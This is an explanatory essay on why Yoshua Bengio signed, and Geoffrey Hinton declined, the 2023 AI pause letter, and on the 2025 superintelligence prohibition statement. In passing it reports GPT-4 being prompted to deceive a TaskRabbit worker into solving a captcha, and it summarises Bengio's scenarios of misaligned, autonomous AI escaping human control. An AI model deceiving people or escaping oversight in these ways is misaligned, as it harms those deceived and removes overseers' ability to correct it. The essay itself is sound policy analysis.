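# Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton on pausing AI and prohibiting superintelligence, 2023 to 2026

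## The two appeals and the two scientists

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton are computer scientists whose research made much of present-day artificial intelligence possible, and both now warn the public about where it may lead. *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the newest language model from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Bengio signed the letter. Hinton did not, and he soon dismissed the idea of a pause as unrealistic. On 22 October 2025 the institute published a second appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a prohibition, with no end date, on developing AI that outperforms all humans at most or essentially all cognitive tasks. Both men signed it.

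### The two scientists

Both men built their careers on artificial neural networks, which are programs made up of many simple units, loosely analogous to brain cells, with weighted connections between them. Engineers feed the network examples, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs improve, so nobody writes out the rules the program follows. "Deep" learning is the same procedure in a network with many layers of units. The language models behind today's chatbots are deep networks trained on enormous quantities of text.

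Hinton began graduate work at the University of Edinburgh in 1972, three years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their book on perceptrons, an early kind of neural network. Neural networks were then in disrepute, according to *Neural Net Worth* in Communications of the ACM. By 2019 he was a vice president and engineering fellow at Google, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto and chief scientific adviser to the Vector Institute, according to the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM, 2019). He still worked for Google when the 2023 letter came out, so its request applied to his own employer. He resigned later that year to speak more freely about the risks of AI, according to *Tech Titans and Top Execs Unite to Halt the Race* (Urdiales Antelo, 2025). Between the two appeals, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) awarded him and John Hopfield the Nobel Prize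 in Physics for discoveries and inventions that underlie machine learning with neural networks. It credited Hinton in particular with a method that finds properties in data on its own.

Bengio is a professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Mila, Quebec's artificial intelligence institute, where he was scientific director at the time of the 2023 letter. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build guardrails for agentic AI, systems that carry out tasks rather than only answer questions. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reports that many LawZero contributors and Mila members signed the 2025 statement alongside him.

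In March 2019 ACM named Bengio and Hinton, with Yann LeCun of New York University and Facebook, as winners of the 2018 Turing Award, the top prize in computer science. The three had worked, partly together and partly apart, on the theory of neural networks and on the engineering that made them useful for tasks such as recognising speech and images. In the citation, reproduced in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019), ACM credits them with making deep neural networks "a critical component of computing". The award is the main reason the press treats Bengio's and Hinton's views on AI risk as news, but a prize for building neural networks does not by itself make anyone an authority on whether a government could stop other people from building them.

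### Training, misuse and loss of control

A company makes a language model in a training run, which can use a large number of specialised chips for weeks or months. Once the run has produced the model's weights, the company can sell access to the model without further training. A pause on training therefore delays only new models and leaves all released models in service.

The 2023 letter set its ceiling at GPT-4 without defining "powerful". Kahn (2023) pointed this out in his report on the letter that day, *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, and added that capability had lately tended to go with model size and the number of chips needed for training. Two days later, the institute gave its own answer in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It wrote that most researchers regard the total computation in a training run as a good proxy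 for how powerful a system is, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it did not propose a number.

Computation is a practical measure because an inspector could in principle count chips and training hours before anybody knows what a new model will be able to do. It is also a rough measure, because better training methods get more capability out of the same computation. A fixed threshold would therefore gradually stop matching the GPT-4 level that the signatories had in mind. The request concerned only frontier AI, the field's term for the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

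The institute was concerned about two broad kinds of danger, and the dispute over both appeals is hard to understand without distinguishing between them. Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool. The institute's FAQs gave the example of a model for generating therapeutic drugs, which researchers showed in 2022 could instead generate new biochemical weapons. The model did what its users told it to do, and the danger lay in what someone might ask for.

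In loss of control, by contrast, an AI system pursues ends that people did not choose and cannot correct. The system itself is the source of the harm, even if the user meant well. The 2023 letter refers to "digital minds" that not even their creators can "understand, predict, or reliably control", and includes the question, "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" In some cases, people and the system both play a part. The FAQs also cite OpenAI's finding that people could prompt GPT-4 to trick a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, into completing a captcha, the test that websites use to keep programs out.

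The distinction matters for policy because the two dangers need different remedies. Keeping a dangerous model away from criminals gives some protection against misuse, but none against a model that its own careful makers cannot steer. Bengio named both dangers in the comment he attached to his 2025 signature, asking for AI "fundamentally incapable of harming people, whether through misalignment or malicious use". Misalignment is a gap between what a system pursues and what its makers intended, and it is the most discussed route to loss of control.

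### The 2023 letter

The institute's staff wrote the 2023 letter after consulting several outside experts, including Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. The other signatories first heard of it when the institute asked them to sign.

Its central request was for "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. In its FAQs, the institute described the organisations affected as "a very small pool of actors". The pause was to be public, include all the key actors, and be verifiable, so that each party could check that the others were complying. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium.

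Kahn noticed that the drafters did not explain how the pause would be verified. The obvious way to verify a halt in training is to track "large pools of computational capability", but the letter lists this as a task for future authorities, among the institutions that developers and policymakers should create in parallel with the pause. The signatories were therefore asking for an immediate, verifiable pause before the means of verifying it were in place.

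The labs were to spend the six months working with independent experts on shared safety protocols, audited by outside specialists. The protocols were meant to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The list of proposals for policymakers was longer and included new regulatory authorities, liability for harm caused by AI, watermarks to distinguish synthetic material from real, and public funding for technical safety research. The institute acknowledged in its FAQs that all this would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and presented the pause as a way to channel political will.

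The letter's signatories wanted work on existing AI systems to continue, with an emphasis on making them more accurate, interpretable and trustworthy. They did not ask anyone to withdraw a product or to stop AI research in general. None of the major AI companies paused, as O'Brien (2025) noted in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*. Elon Musk, the letter's most prominent signatory, was quietly founding an AI company at the time.

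The letter is dated 22 March 2023 but reached the press a week later. Kahn counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March. The text had leaked onto social media before the embargo lifted, and pranksters added the names of some people who had never signed. The Future of Life Institute then tightened its checks. In 2026 the institute's page for the letter showed 31,810 signatures. Its *FLI Open Letters*, a list from before the 2025 statement was added, has the same figure, so the count appears to have stopped changing some time ago.

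### The 2025 statement

The second appeal is much shorter. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" and set two conditions for lifting it. Scientists must broadly agree that developers will do the work "safely and controllably", and the project must have "strong public buy-in". This conditional prohibition has no end date and would stay in force until somebody showed that both conditions were met.

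In a short preamble, the institute writes that many leading AI companies aim to build superintelligence within the coming decade, and that this has raised worries ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to human extinction. Its stated aim is to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Common knowledge is stronger than widespread opinion because it requires people to know that others share their view. A public list of names can create it even if no signatory changes his mind.

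The institute's own texts differ slightly on what the ban would cover. The preamble describes systems that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The press release for the launch, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), sets a lower bar of "most cognitive tasks". Hardin adds that the signatories would not ban controllable AI tools for specific problems in fields such as health, energy and education.

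The signatories also do not say who should impose the prohibition. O'Brien took the statement to be aimed at Google, OpenAI, Meta and their rivals, but companies can only abstain from the work themselves, so a prohibition would have to come from a government. Max Tegmark, the institute's president and a professor at MIT, told O'Brien that he had written to the chief executives of all the major American developers without expecting them to sign. He hoped instead to stigmatise the race until "the U.S. government just steps in".

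The statement was launched on 22 October 2025. O'Brien reported it that day, and the institute gives the same date in its newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. On the institute's website, however, the press release is now dated 27 March 2026, and another page lists the statement under 22 September 2025.

Signatures came in far faster than in 2023. Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000 on the day of the launch and BetaKit more than 1,500, and by that evening the institute claimed over 15,000. The total was almost 65,000 when the October newsletter went out. Just over a month after the launch it had passed 120,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Congress Considers Banning State AI Laws... Again*, and in 2026 the institute's website showed 134,015, a little over four times the figure for the 2023 letter. Of the first 71,390 people, some 5,000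 had signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō. Because anyone may sign either text, the totals are poor evidence of what AI researchers think, though they are a fair measure of how many people each campaign reached.

### How the two texts differ

| | 2023 letter | 2025 statement |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Development of superintelligence |
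| Duration | At least six months | No end date |
| Addressee | All AI labs, then governments if the labs did not act quickly | Nobody named |
| Condition for ending | None beyond the passage of time | Broad scientific consensus on safety and control, and strong public buy-in |

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that organised a separate 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, contrasted the two appeals in its newsletter. It said that the 2023 letter asked for a specific policy on a clear time frame, while the strength of the 2025 statement lay in the breadth of its coalition. That seems right, and it helps explain why the 2025 statement has so little detail, since any detail about enforcement would have given some signatory a reason to drop out.

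The 2025 statement is plainly more radical than the 2023 letter in how long its halt would last. Under the letter, training could resume after six months unless somebody made the case for a longer halt. The statement shifts the burden of proof to those who want to lift the ban, which otherwise continues. Russell, who signed both, however, denied that the 2025 statement was "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures, which is roughly how regulators already treat a new drug.

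The 2023 letter was stricter, however, about what had to stop. It would have immediately halted the next large training run at a few identifiable companies, at real cost to them. The 2025 statement concerns a kind of system that nobody had yet built, and a company could go well past GPT-4 without breaching it, as long as its work did not count as developing superintelligence. A person could therefore consistently reject an immediate halt as unworkable but accept the 2025 statement, or accept a six-month delay but object to a ban that could last for decades.

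The texts are closer in principle than the table suggests. The 2023 letter already contains the view that developers should build powerful AI "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable, but it did not make that confidence a condition for ending the pause. Two and a half years later, the institute made a similar standard the first condition for lifting a ban.

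## Why Bengio signed the pause letter in 2023

Bengio gave his reasons in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, a spring 2023 post on his website. In the Turing test, a person exchanges messages with an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is a human or a machine. Bengio thought the newest language models already passed and could make people believe they were talking to a human. He ended the post with sceptical questions and his answers, which show most clearly what he did and did not expect of the letter.

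### The argument from speed

Bengio signed the letter partly because AI had accelerated in a way he had not foreseen. He wrote that he "probably would not have signed such a letter a year ago". He also thought the arrival of ChatGPT had increased commercial competition tenfold, and he feared that developers would rush out giant systems and abandon the transparency and open science of the previous decade. In such a market, a cautious company loses ground to a careless one. He suspected that many people inside the companies were hoping for regulation that would bind everyone equally.

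Laws and regulations take time to pass, and societies take time to adapt to new technology. If developers move faster than legislators, a government that waits for clear proof of danger will regulate too late. Bengio concluded that somebody had to raise the alarm early, and he saw the letter as a way to do it.

He described his surprise in more detail that August, in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed than reassured. GPT-4 was then visibly better at deliberate reasoning, which he had spent years trying to add to neural networks. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had not fundamentally changed the design and had mainly used more computation and more or better data. He thought that if scale alone could achieve that much, small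 improvements in method might close the rest of the gap to human ability within years.

In the August post he put human-level AI 5 to 20 years away, with 90% confidence. He had previously expected it to take decades to centuries. His other figures from that year differ slightly. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, posted in June, he gave the same range for superhuman AI with 95% confidence, and said his earlier forecast had been 20 to 100 years. He told The New Yorker Radio Hour that most AI researchers had expected human-level intelligence in perhaps 50 years. These are rough personal estimates, and none of them appears in the spring post.

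The argument from speed requires only that developers can outpace legislators, which was as true for a 20-year horizon as for a 5-year one. It is weaker as an argument for a pause in particular. If law is slow, the obvious response is to start legislating at once. Halting the training of new models helps only by gaining time, and six months is not much time for a parliament.

At the online press conference for the letter's launch on 29 March, Bengio conceded that six months would not be enough to find all the solutions, "but we have to start somewhere", according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. He told BetaKit that he liked Canada's Bill C-27, then before parliament, because it put the principles into the law and left the details to regulations that officials could change quickly. He also said the industry could not regulate itself.

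### Which dangers carried the argument

In a question-and-answer list he wrote himself, Bengio explained why he had signed. He worried first about machines that can pass for human beings, and about people who might use them for political ends "at the expense of democracy". He also thought that increasingly powerful tools could strengthen a few individuals, companies or countries at everyone else's expense, which would endanger democracy, the balance of global security and even markets, which need competition.

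These are mostly dangers of misuse. Bengio considered what malicious or careless people could do with tools like GPT-4 and their successors over the next few years both very dangerous and likely. He wrote that the letter did not claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous, and that such a claim would have been "technically wrong". He answered the charge of science fiction by citing harms that researchers had already documented, such as discrimination and military drones that can kill autonomously.

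Bengio also wrote that he was "not aligned" with many of the things people had written about existential and long-term risk under the name of longtermism, the view that the welfare of far-future generations should weigh heavily in decisions made today. Longtermists have written much of the literature on human extinction. Bengio wanted to weigh every risk by its size and probability, and he thought that risks become more uncertain the further off they are. He considered harm to people already alive more tangible and did not want anyone to ignore it.

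Loss of control was a lesser reason for Bengio to sign. He wrote that nobody could guarantee that "dangerous autonomous AI systems" would not appear in the foreseeable future, and that researchers should study this longer-term risk as well as disinformation. The Future of Life Institute's letter gave the risk more prominence. One of its rhetorical questions is whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Bengio evidently accepted this wording.

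A pause on training was not well suited to the dangers Bengio put first. Propagandists could have kept using GPT-4 during the six months. At the press conference he also called for watermarks on AI-generated material, which would address disinformation more directly. The pause does fit his worry that successor models would give propagandists better tools. It might also have reduced the concentration of power somewhat, because barring models more powerful than GPT-4 would have let OpenAI's rivals catch up, but it would have done nothing about the power of the large companies as a group.

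In his August account of the decision to sign, Bengio gave a more technical reason for worrying about misuse. Language models had absorbed a great deal of knowledge about society, which bad actors could one day exploit. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a small set of examples, could turn an apparently harmless model to malicious ends at almost no cost, and even a well-chosen instruction might be enough. On this view, only the original training run is expensive, and few companies can afford it, which is a fairly good reason to intervene at that stage. The spring post does not include this argument.

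### Signing without expecting a pause

Bengio did not expect the companies to comply. Asked whether the letter would convince them to slow down, he replied that "even if the hope is slim", it was worth starting a discussion that included society as a whole. He wanted people to know that they would have to make collective choices about these tools. At the press conference he spoke of the need to "raise the flag" and called the letter "just the beginning", with more ambitious and better-developed proposals to follow.

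Bengio had reasonable grounds for signing the letter even though he expected the companies to refuse. He would have welcomed a pause, and wrote that people "must accept a certain slowdown in technological progress" for the sake of safety. He also stated his low expectations in public, so he did not mislead anyone who read his explanation. An open letter also reaches the public and its representatives, who can take notice even if the companies refuse. A refusal may even help persuade legislators that voluntary restraint will not work.

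At the press conference, the institute's Max Tegmark gave a further reason to address all the companies together. He argued that no company could stop alone, so each would want all of them to pause at the same time. A public demand from respected scientists might then give a nervous executive an excuse to be cautious.

Scientists who ask for something unattainable risk their credibility. Critics can argue about whether the request is feasible and ignore the dangers that prompted it, and the signatories may look naive when nothing happens. Bengio did not weigh these risks in his post. A smaller demand, such as the compulsory registration of large models, might have had better odds, but it would probably have attracted much less of the attention he wanted.

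His statement six months later was consistent with this aim. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), Bengio called the "groundswell of alarm" about unregulated AI "the correct reaction". He praised governments for their openness to dialogue and urged them to act swiftly, but did not mention that no pause had happened. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had also signed, complained in the same release that there had been plenty of talk but no new laws. Tegmark told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies either.

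Most early signatories seem to have felt the same way. For *Why They're Worried*, two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), emailed 143 of them, mostly from the first hundred names with public addresses, and received 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter but signed it anyway. Another respondent had not read all of it. But they shared a belief that AI companies were moving too fast and a wish to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public.

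This was a course paper without peer review, and the people who replied may not be typical. The students also interviewed them after the letter had come out, when signers could easily say they had never expected a pause. Even so, the paper is good evidence that signing did not necessarily mean agreeing with the whole text. A signature shows that a person was worried about the pace of AI and willing to say so publicly, but it is little indication of whether he feared extinction or thought a pause was practicable.

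Bengio advised on the draft of the letter and then explained at length why he signed it, so his signature is more informative than most. His post does not suggest that he thought a halt was achievable or that machines were about to escape human control, though readers who saw only the list of names might have concluded both.

### Climate change and the bomb

Bengio used climate change to answer the objection that trying was futile. Activists and scientists had not managed to change the world's course, he wrote, and much of the damage was already done, but nobody should give up, because "every step in the right direction can be helpful". He returned to the comparison in the June FAQ to answer the objection that it was too late to stop superhuman AI. Climate activists have good reason to despair, he argued, but carry on because they can still reduce future harm.

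The comparison with climate change works well for harms that come in degrees. A little less warming means a little less damage, and delaying better propaganda tools by a few months could protect one election. The comparison works less well for loss of control. If a single uncontrollable system would be enough for disaster, reaching it six months later helps only if people use that time to learn how to prevent the disaster. Climate scientists can also measure what they are trying to reduce. In August Bengio acknowledged that AI researchers have no such basis for their forecasts, because nobody has experience with machines more intellectually capable than people. By Bengio's own account, the climate campaign does not seem to be working, so it can justify making an effort but gives little reason to expect success.

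Bengio argued that countries could agree to regulate AI because they had done so with nuclear weapons. "We succeeded in regulating nuclear weapons on a global scale after World War II," he wrote. Mila's short notice of the post, *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, quotes this passage. When David Remnick pressed him about the comparison on The New Yorker Radio Hour, Bengio called arms control "a good model", though "not exactly the same thing". He reasoned that Washington and Moscow had negotiated out of self-interest, because both would lose a nuclear war. In a Global News interview (Mannie, 2023), he said the same would apply to extinction by AI: "It doesn't matter if you're Chinese or Russian or American".

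That is a sound account of why rivals sometimes sign treaties, but it depends on both sides believing in the shared danger. No event by 2023 had demonstrated the danger of AI as the destruction of cities had demonstrated the danger of atomic bombs in 1945, and leading researchers disagreed about whether the danger was real. "Succeeded" is also generous, because arms control treaties have limited the size and spread of nuclear arsenals but left the major powers with their weapons.

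Bengio later pointed out another difference in the FAQ, which is that fissile material is hard to obtain and states guard it closely, whereas anyone can download software. This matters less for training frontier models, which requires many specialised chips, than for finished models that anyone can copy. So the nuclear analogy fits the 2023 letter, which concerned training, better than it fits the misuse of released models, which was Bengio's main worry at the time.

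His less dramatic comparisons are arguably better. Further down the post he listed chemicals, aviation, drugs and cars, which governments regulate heavily but have not banned, and asked why computers should be exempt. These are precedents for regulation but not for a halt. For that, a footnote in the letter cites human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (work that makes a pathogen more dangerous in order to study it) and eugenics.

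### The turn towards loss of control

Bengio's emphasis began to change within two months of the letter. In a Financial Times interview on 18 May, reported in *A.I. pioneer Yoshua Bengio says Big Tech's arms race threatens* (Bove, 2023), he was still warning of a danger to democracy and "the very nature of truth". He also said that people could lose control of more advanced AI within the decade. Four days later he devoted an essay to that possibility, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*.

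In the essay, Bengio hypothesized that engineers should eventually be able to build a machine that learns as well as a person, because brains are biological machines. He argued that such a machine would surpass people because digital systems can copy themselves, pool what the copies have learned and read far more than any human. Engineers already knew how to train systems to pursue goals, he wrote, but a superintelligent system with goals of its own would be dangerous unless those goals strictly included human well-being, and nobody yet knew how to ensure that.

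Bengio thought the simplest way such a system could come about was for someone to build it deliberately. Once a recipe was public, a single genocidal person with the means could follow it. Armies and companies might also build one by accident if competition led them to give their systems more and more autonomy. The deliberate route combines the two kinds of danger, since it begins with misuse and ends with a system that nobody can stop. It also means that a recipe for safe AI is not enough, because somebody else could ignore it.

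Bengio's proposal had also changed. He wrote that banning systems "beyond the abilities of GPT-4" that have autonomy and agency would be "a good start". This ban kept the letter's threshold but applied only to systems that act on their own, and it had no time limit. He was therefore considering an open-ended ban on one kind of advanced AI more than two years before the 2025 statement.

At the end of May, Fortune (2023) reported, he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction, together with Hinton and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In the June FAQ he invited experts to estimate the danger for themselves by splitting it into four probabilities, all on the assumption that governments made no relevant change to regulation:

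- P_A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a price that a midsize company can afford.
- P_B: given A, someone will deliberately instruct such a system to do something catastrophic.
- P_C: given A, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- P_D: given A and either B or C, existing defences will protect humanity.

The overall risk is then approximately

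P_A × (1 − (1 − P_B)(1 − P_C)) × (1 − P_D).

The middle term is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent. Setting every probability at one half, as an illustration, gives a risk of about 19%. Bengio did not claim to know the true values. The exercise shows how far his thinking had moved, because he now treated both misuse and loss of control as routes to the same catastrophe.

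The clearest change is in how Bengio treated uncertainty. In the spring he had stressed that distant risks are less certain and present harms more tangible. In June he had a fictional sceptic make a stronger version of that argument, that extinction is so uncertain that people should basically ignore it. Bengio replied that "unlikely" and "uncertain" mean different things, and that a plausible scenario with unclear details calls for more investigation. He also gave much more weight to the size of the possible loss. He still cared about present harms, and compared ignoring either kind of risk to ignoring future sea levels because there are already droughts.

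Bengio's own chronology suggests that he did not yet hold these views in March, rather than that he held them and played them down for a public that already found the letter alarmist. He had read Stuart Russell's book on the control of superhuman AI before it came out in 2019. He wrote in August that he had understood the argument but had not fully digested what it meant for his own career. When he explained why he signed, he again put bad actors first, and only then described reading more about AI safety and concluding that "we do not yet know how to make an AI agent controllable".

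Bengio's account is a recollection, and he warned in the same August post that bias probably still affected his thinking. It agrees with what he told Time late that month, when he described a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT and, according to the magazine, took all winter and much of the spring to adjust to it. If so, he signed the letter partway through changing his mind. In the August post, he also denied ever saying that he felt "lost" over his life's work, as a BBC headline had claimed in May. He had said that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers on the idea that AI would do good.

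## Why Hinton did not sign the pause letter

Hinton gave two reasons for not signing the 2023 letter. While he worked for Google, he did not want to criticise it or any other AI company in public. After he left, he said that no pause was going to happen, whoever asked for one. Only the second reason is an objection to the letter, and it is slightly odd, because he said in the same week that stopping might be the rational thing to do.

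### Silence while at Google

Metz (2023), in *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, broke the news of Hinton's resignation in the New York Times on 1 May. He reported in one sentence that Hinton had not signed the letter and did not want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. Metz did not quote Hinton as saying that one fact explained the other.

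Hinton objected to how the Times had presented his motives. In a Twitter post the same day, he said he had left to discuss AI's dangers "without considering how this impacts Google", according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023). He denied leaving to criticise the company, which he thought had acted very responsibly.

He explained this concern more fully a week later, in an interview in PBS's *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of the “Existential Threat” of AI* (2023). He said that people who talk to the press while a company is paying them should consider how their words will affect it, and that he did not think it honest to take the company's money and ignore its interests. Signing the letter would have meant publicly asking his own employer to halt its most ambitious work. But when the interviewer asked what he could say now that he could not have said a few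 months earlier, he answered, "Not much, really", so he does not seem to have been withholding many complaints about Google.

The letter also reached the press, on 29 March 2023, while Hinton was still deciding whether to leave Google, or very soon after. In a conference interview transcribed in Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024), he recalled becoming acutely aware of the danger at the beginning of 2023. He had been trying to work out how analog hardware could run a language model on 30 watts instead of megawatts. The work convinced him that digital systems have an advantage brains can't match, because identical copies can each study different data and then pool what they have learned. Around March he talked to other people who were frightened, and they encouraged him to go public. He then decided to leave, partly for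 that reason and partly because he was 75, the age at which he had planned to retire. He gave notice in April.

A job at Google did not make signing impossible. Inquirer Technology's *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be ‘more urgent’* (2023), a copy of a Reuters interview with Hinton, mentions that researchers at DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, signed the letter. But Hinton was a vice president and Google's most famous scientist, and the press would probably have read his signature as a judgment of the company. He seems to have stayed silent out of discretion, and nothing in his own account suggests that Google forbade him to speak.

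Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, said she was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power there, according to AP's *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions*. She wanted him to have addressed harms that AI was already doing, such as spreading discrimination and hate speech, and especially Google's 2020 removal of Timnit Gebru, who had studied the harms of large language models. Her complaint was about much more than the pause letter.

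Hinton's job can explain why he kept quiet in March, but not why he still didn't sign in May, when he had resigned and was free to do so. The letter was still open. Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that it had more than 27,000 signatures, several thousand fewer than its eventual total. Hinton spent the week after his resignation telling interviewers that the request for a pause made no sense.

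### Why he thought a pause would not happen

Hinton first explained his decision on CNN on 2 May. Korn's *Why the ‘Godfather of AI’ decided he had to ‘blow the whistle’* quotes him telling Jake Tapper "I don't think we can stop the progress" and saying he had not signed because "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't". The next day he spoke by video to MIT Technology Review's EmTech Digital conference. According to a machine transcript on the website Coconote, he said it was "completely naive" to expect a halt and "silly to sign petitions saying please stop now". He told Reuters on 5 May that a pause was "utterly unrealistic", and on 9 May PBS broadcast him calling it "completely unrealistic".

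Hinton never set out the whole argument in one place, but his interviews from that year supply four premises:

1. Companies compete, so no company will stop while its rivals carry on.
2. States compete, so no government will stop its own companies while another country's carry on.
3. Nobody can reliably detect secret AI research, so states could not trust an agreement to stop together.
4. AI is so useful that governments and companies will not give it up in any case.

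To support the premise about companies, he said at EmTech that the world had already had a "holiday" of several years from about 2017. Google had developed the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, but had kept its systems from the public because it feared for its reputation and knew that people might abuse them. This could last only while there was a single leader. Once OpenAI had built similar systems with Microsoft's money, and Microsoft had decided to release them, Google had little choice. He had told The Guardian that Google was behaving as responsibly as anyone could expect under capitalism, but that the law obliged it to serve its shareholders, which is "a very different thing" from serving everybody (quoted in Royle, 2023, *‘Godfather of A.I.’ says Elon Musk and the White House have asked*).

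The example is a good one, but Google only held back from releasing AI systems and kept building them. The 2023 letter called for a pause in training, which would set a company back further, since a firm that keeps training in private can still catch up quickly when a rival releases something. If competition ended the milder restraint, Hinton had reason to doubt that companies would volunteer for the stricter one.

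Competition between companies does not by itself rule out a pause, because a government can bind every company in its territory at once. The letter called for governments to do this if the labs did not act. Hinton's argument therefore also depended on competition between states. In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he said that if everyone in the United States stopped, "China would just get a big lead". At EmTech he said that armies would use AI in weapons, and that for this reason alone governments would not stop developing it.

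Hinton knew, however, that rival states sometimes sign treaties, and he liked to say that Americans and Chinese were "all in the same boat". His answer to the idea of a treaty was that violations would be hard to detect. "With nuclear tests, you can verify them," he told the radio programme The World, but with AI research it would be "almost impossible to verify that some people are not doing it secretly". The remark appears in KSL's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google, says new tools could become 'master manipulators'*. A government that cannot check on its rival has to assume that the rival is cheating, which gives it a motive to cheat too.

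In a New Yorker Radio Hour interview with Joshua Rothman late in 2023, Hinton discussed whether a world authority strong enough to overrule everybody could stop AI. He said that "if the UN really worked", something like it could possibly do so (transcript, WNYC Studios, *Geoffrey Hinton*). Even then he doubted it, because AI had so much to offer medicine and could give a nation with autonomous weapons such an advantage.

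Each premise therefore rules out an objection that the previous one leaves open, and the argument is tighter than the scattered quotations suggest. But Hinton offered little evidence that the premises about China and detection were true. He also disclaimed expertise in policy. "I'm not a policy guy," he told The Guardian, and he told the BBC that he was an expert on the science and not on policy. Those disclaimers are hard to reconcile with "utterly unrealistic", which is a confident forecast about politics.

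The argument also works better against an indefinite halt than against the six-month pause the letter requested. It is not obvious that China could have built a big lead in six months, and the request also covered Chinese labs and allowed work on existing systems to continue. Hinton described the letter to CNN as a "petition saying we should stop working on AI", which is a much larger demand. He may have been speaking loosely on live television, but several of his objections work only against that larger demand.

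### Would a pause have been wrong?

Newspapers tended to report that Hinton "disagreed with" a pause, which could mean either that he predicted it would not happen or that he thought the world would be better off without one. Someone can believe that a pause will not happen and still wish for one.

Some of Hinton's remarks do sound like a judgement that development should continue. He told the BBC that in the shorter term he expected many more benefits than risks, "so I don't think we should stop developing this stuff". In a Twitter post of 5 May, he wrote that there was so much possible benefit that people should "continue to develop it but also put comparable resources into making sure it's safe" (Daniel, 2023, *The 'godfather of A.I.' says his technology is a bigger threat*). He also kept his investment in Cohere, a company that builds language models, and told an audience member who asked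 about it at EmTech that the models were going to be very helpful.

Hinton also argued that development should continue for the sake of safety. He told The World that people need to "develop these things so we can figure out what the problems are". On PBS he said that anybody who has written a computer program knows how quickly a little testing shows that they had not understood it. He thought philosophers could not work out in advance how to control a superintelligence, so the people building it would have to run "lots of little experiments" as they went along, before it got out of control. If he is right, a long halt would deprive safety researchers of the systems they most need to study.

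When an interviewer at EmTech asked Hinton why people should not just stop developing AI, he replied that, for anyone who took the existential risk seriously, as he now did, it "might be quite sensible to just stop developing these things any further". He said that stopping might even be rational, but that there was no way it would happen. When Rothman asked him much the same question months later, Hinton said it was "not unreasonable to say we'd be better off without this", as people might have been better off without fossil fuels, but "It's not going to happen".

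Hinton had also told the New York Times, in the interview announcing his departure, that companies should not "scale this up more until they have understood whether they can control it". Scaling up means training bigger models with more computation and data, so a company that took this advice would have had to stop training models larger than its current ones. That is very close to what the signatories wanted, and arguably stricter, because it had no six-month limit and would have lasted until researchers understood whether they could control AI, which Hinton suspected they might never understand.

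He said this in late April, yet wrote on 5 May that people should continue to develop AI. The simplest explanation is that he distinguished developing AI from scaling it up. Engineers can improve a model's medical uses, or study its failures, without training a larger one. Most of the benefits that Hinton listed on PBS, such as reading scans, designing materials for solar cells and predicting floods, did not obviously depend on a chatbot bigger than GPT-4. On this reading, he wanted to keep the technology but hold back its growth, and did not object to the substance of the letter.

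Hinton may also have been telling the Times what companies ought to do, and later saying what he thought anyone could usefully ask of them. Or he may just have been thinking aloud, in a fortnight when, by his own account, he got a request to talk every two minutes. His remark about needing to develop AI to discover its problems is the hardest to reconcile with what he told the Times. Perhaps he meant that researchers should experiment thoroughly on each generation of models before anyone built the next, which would make the two statements consistent, but he did not say so.

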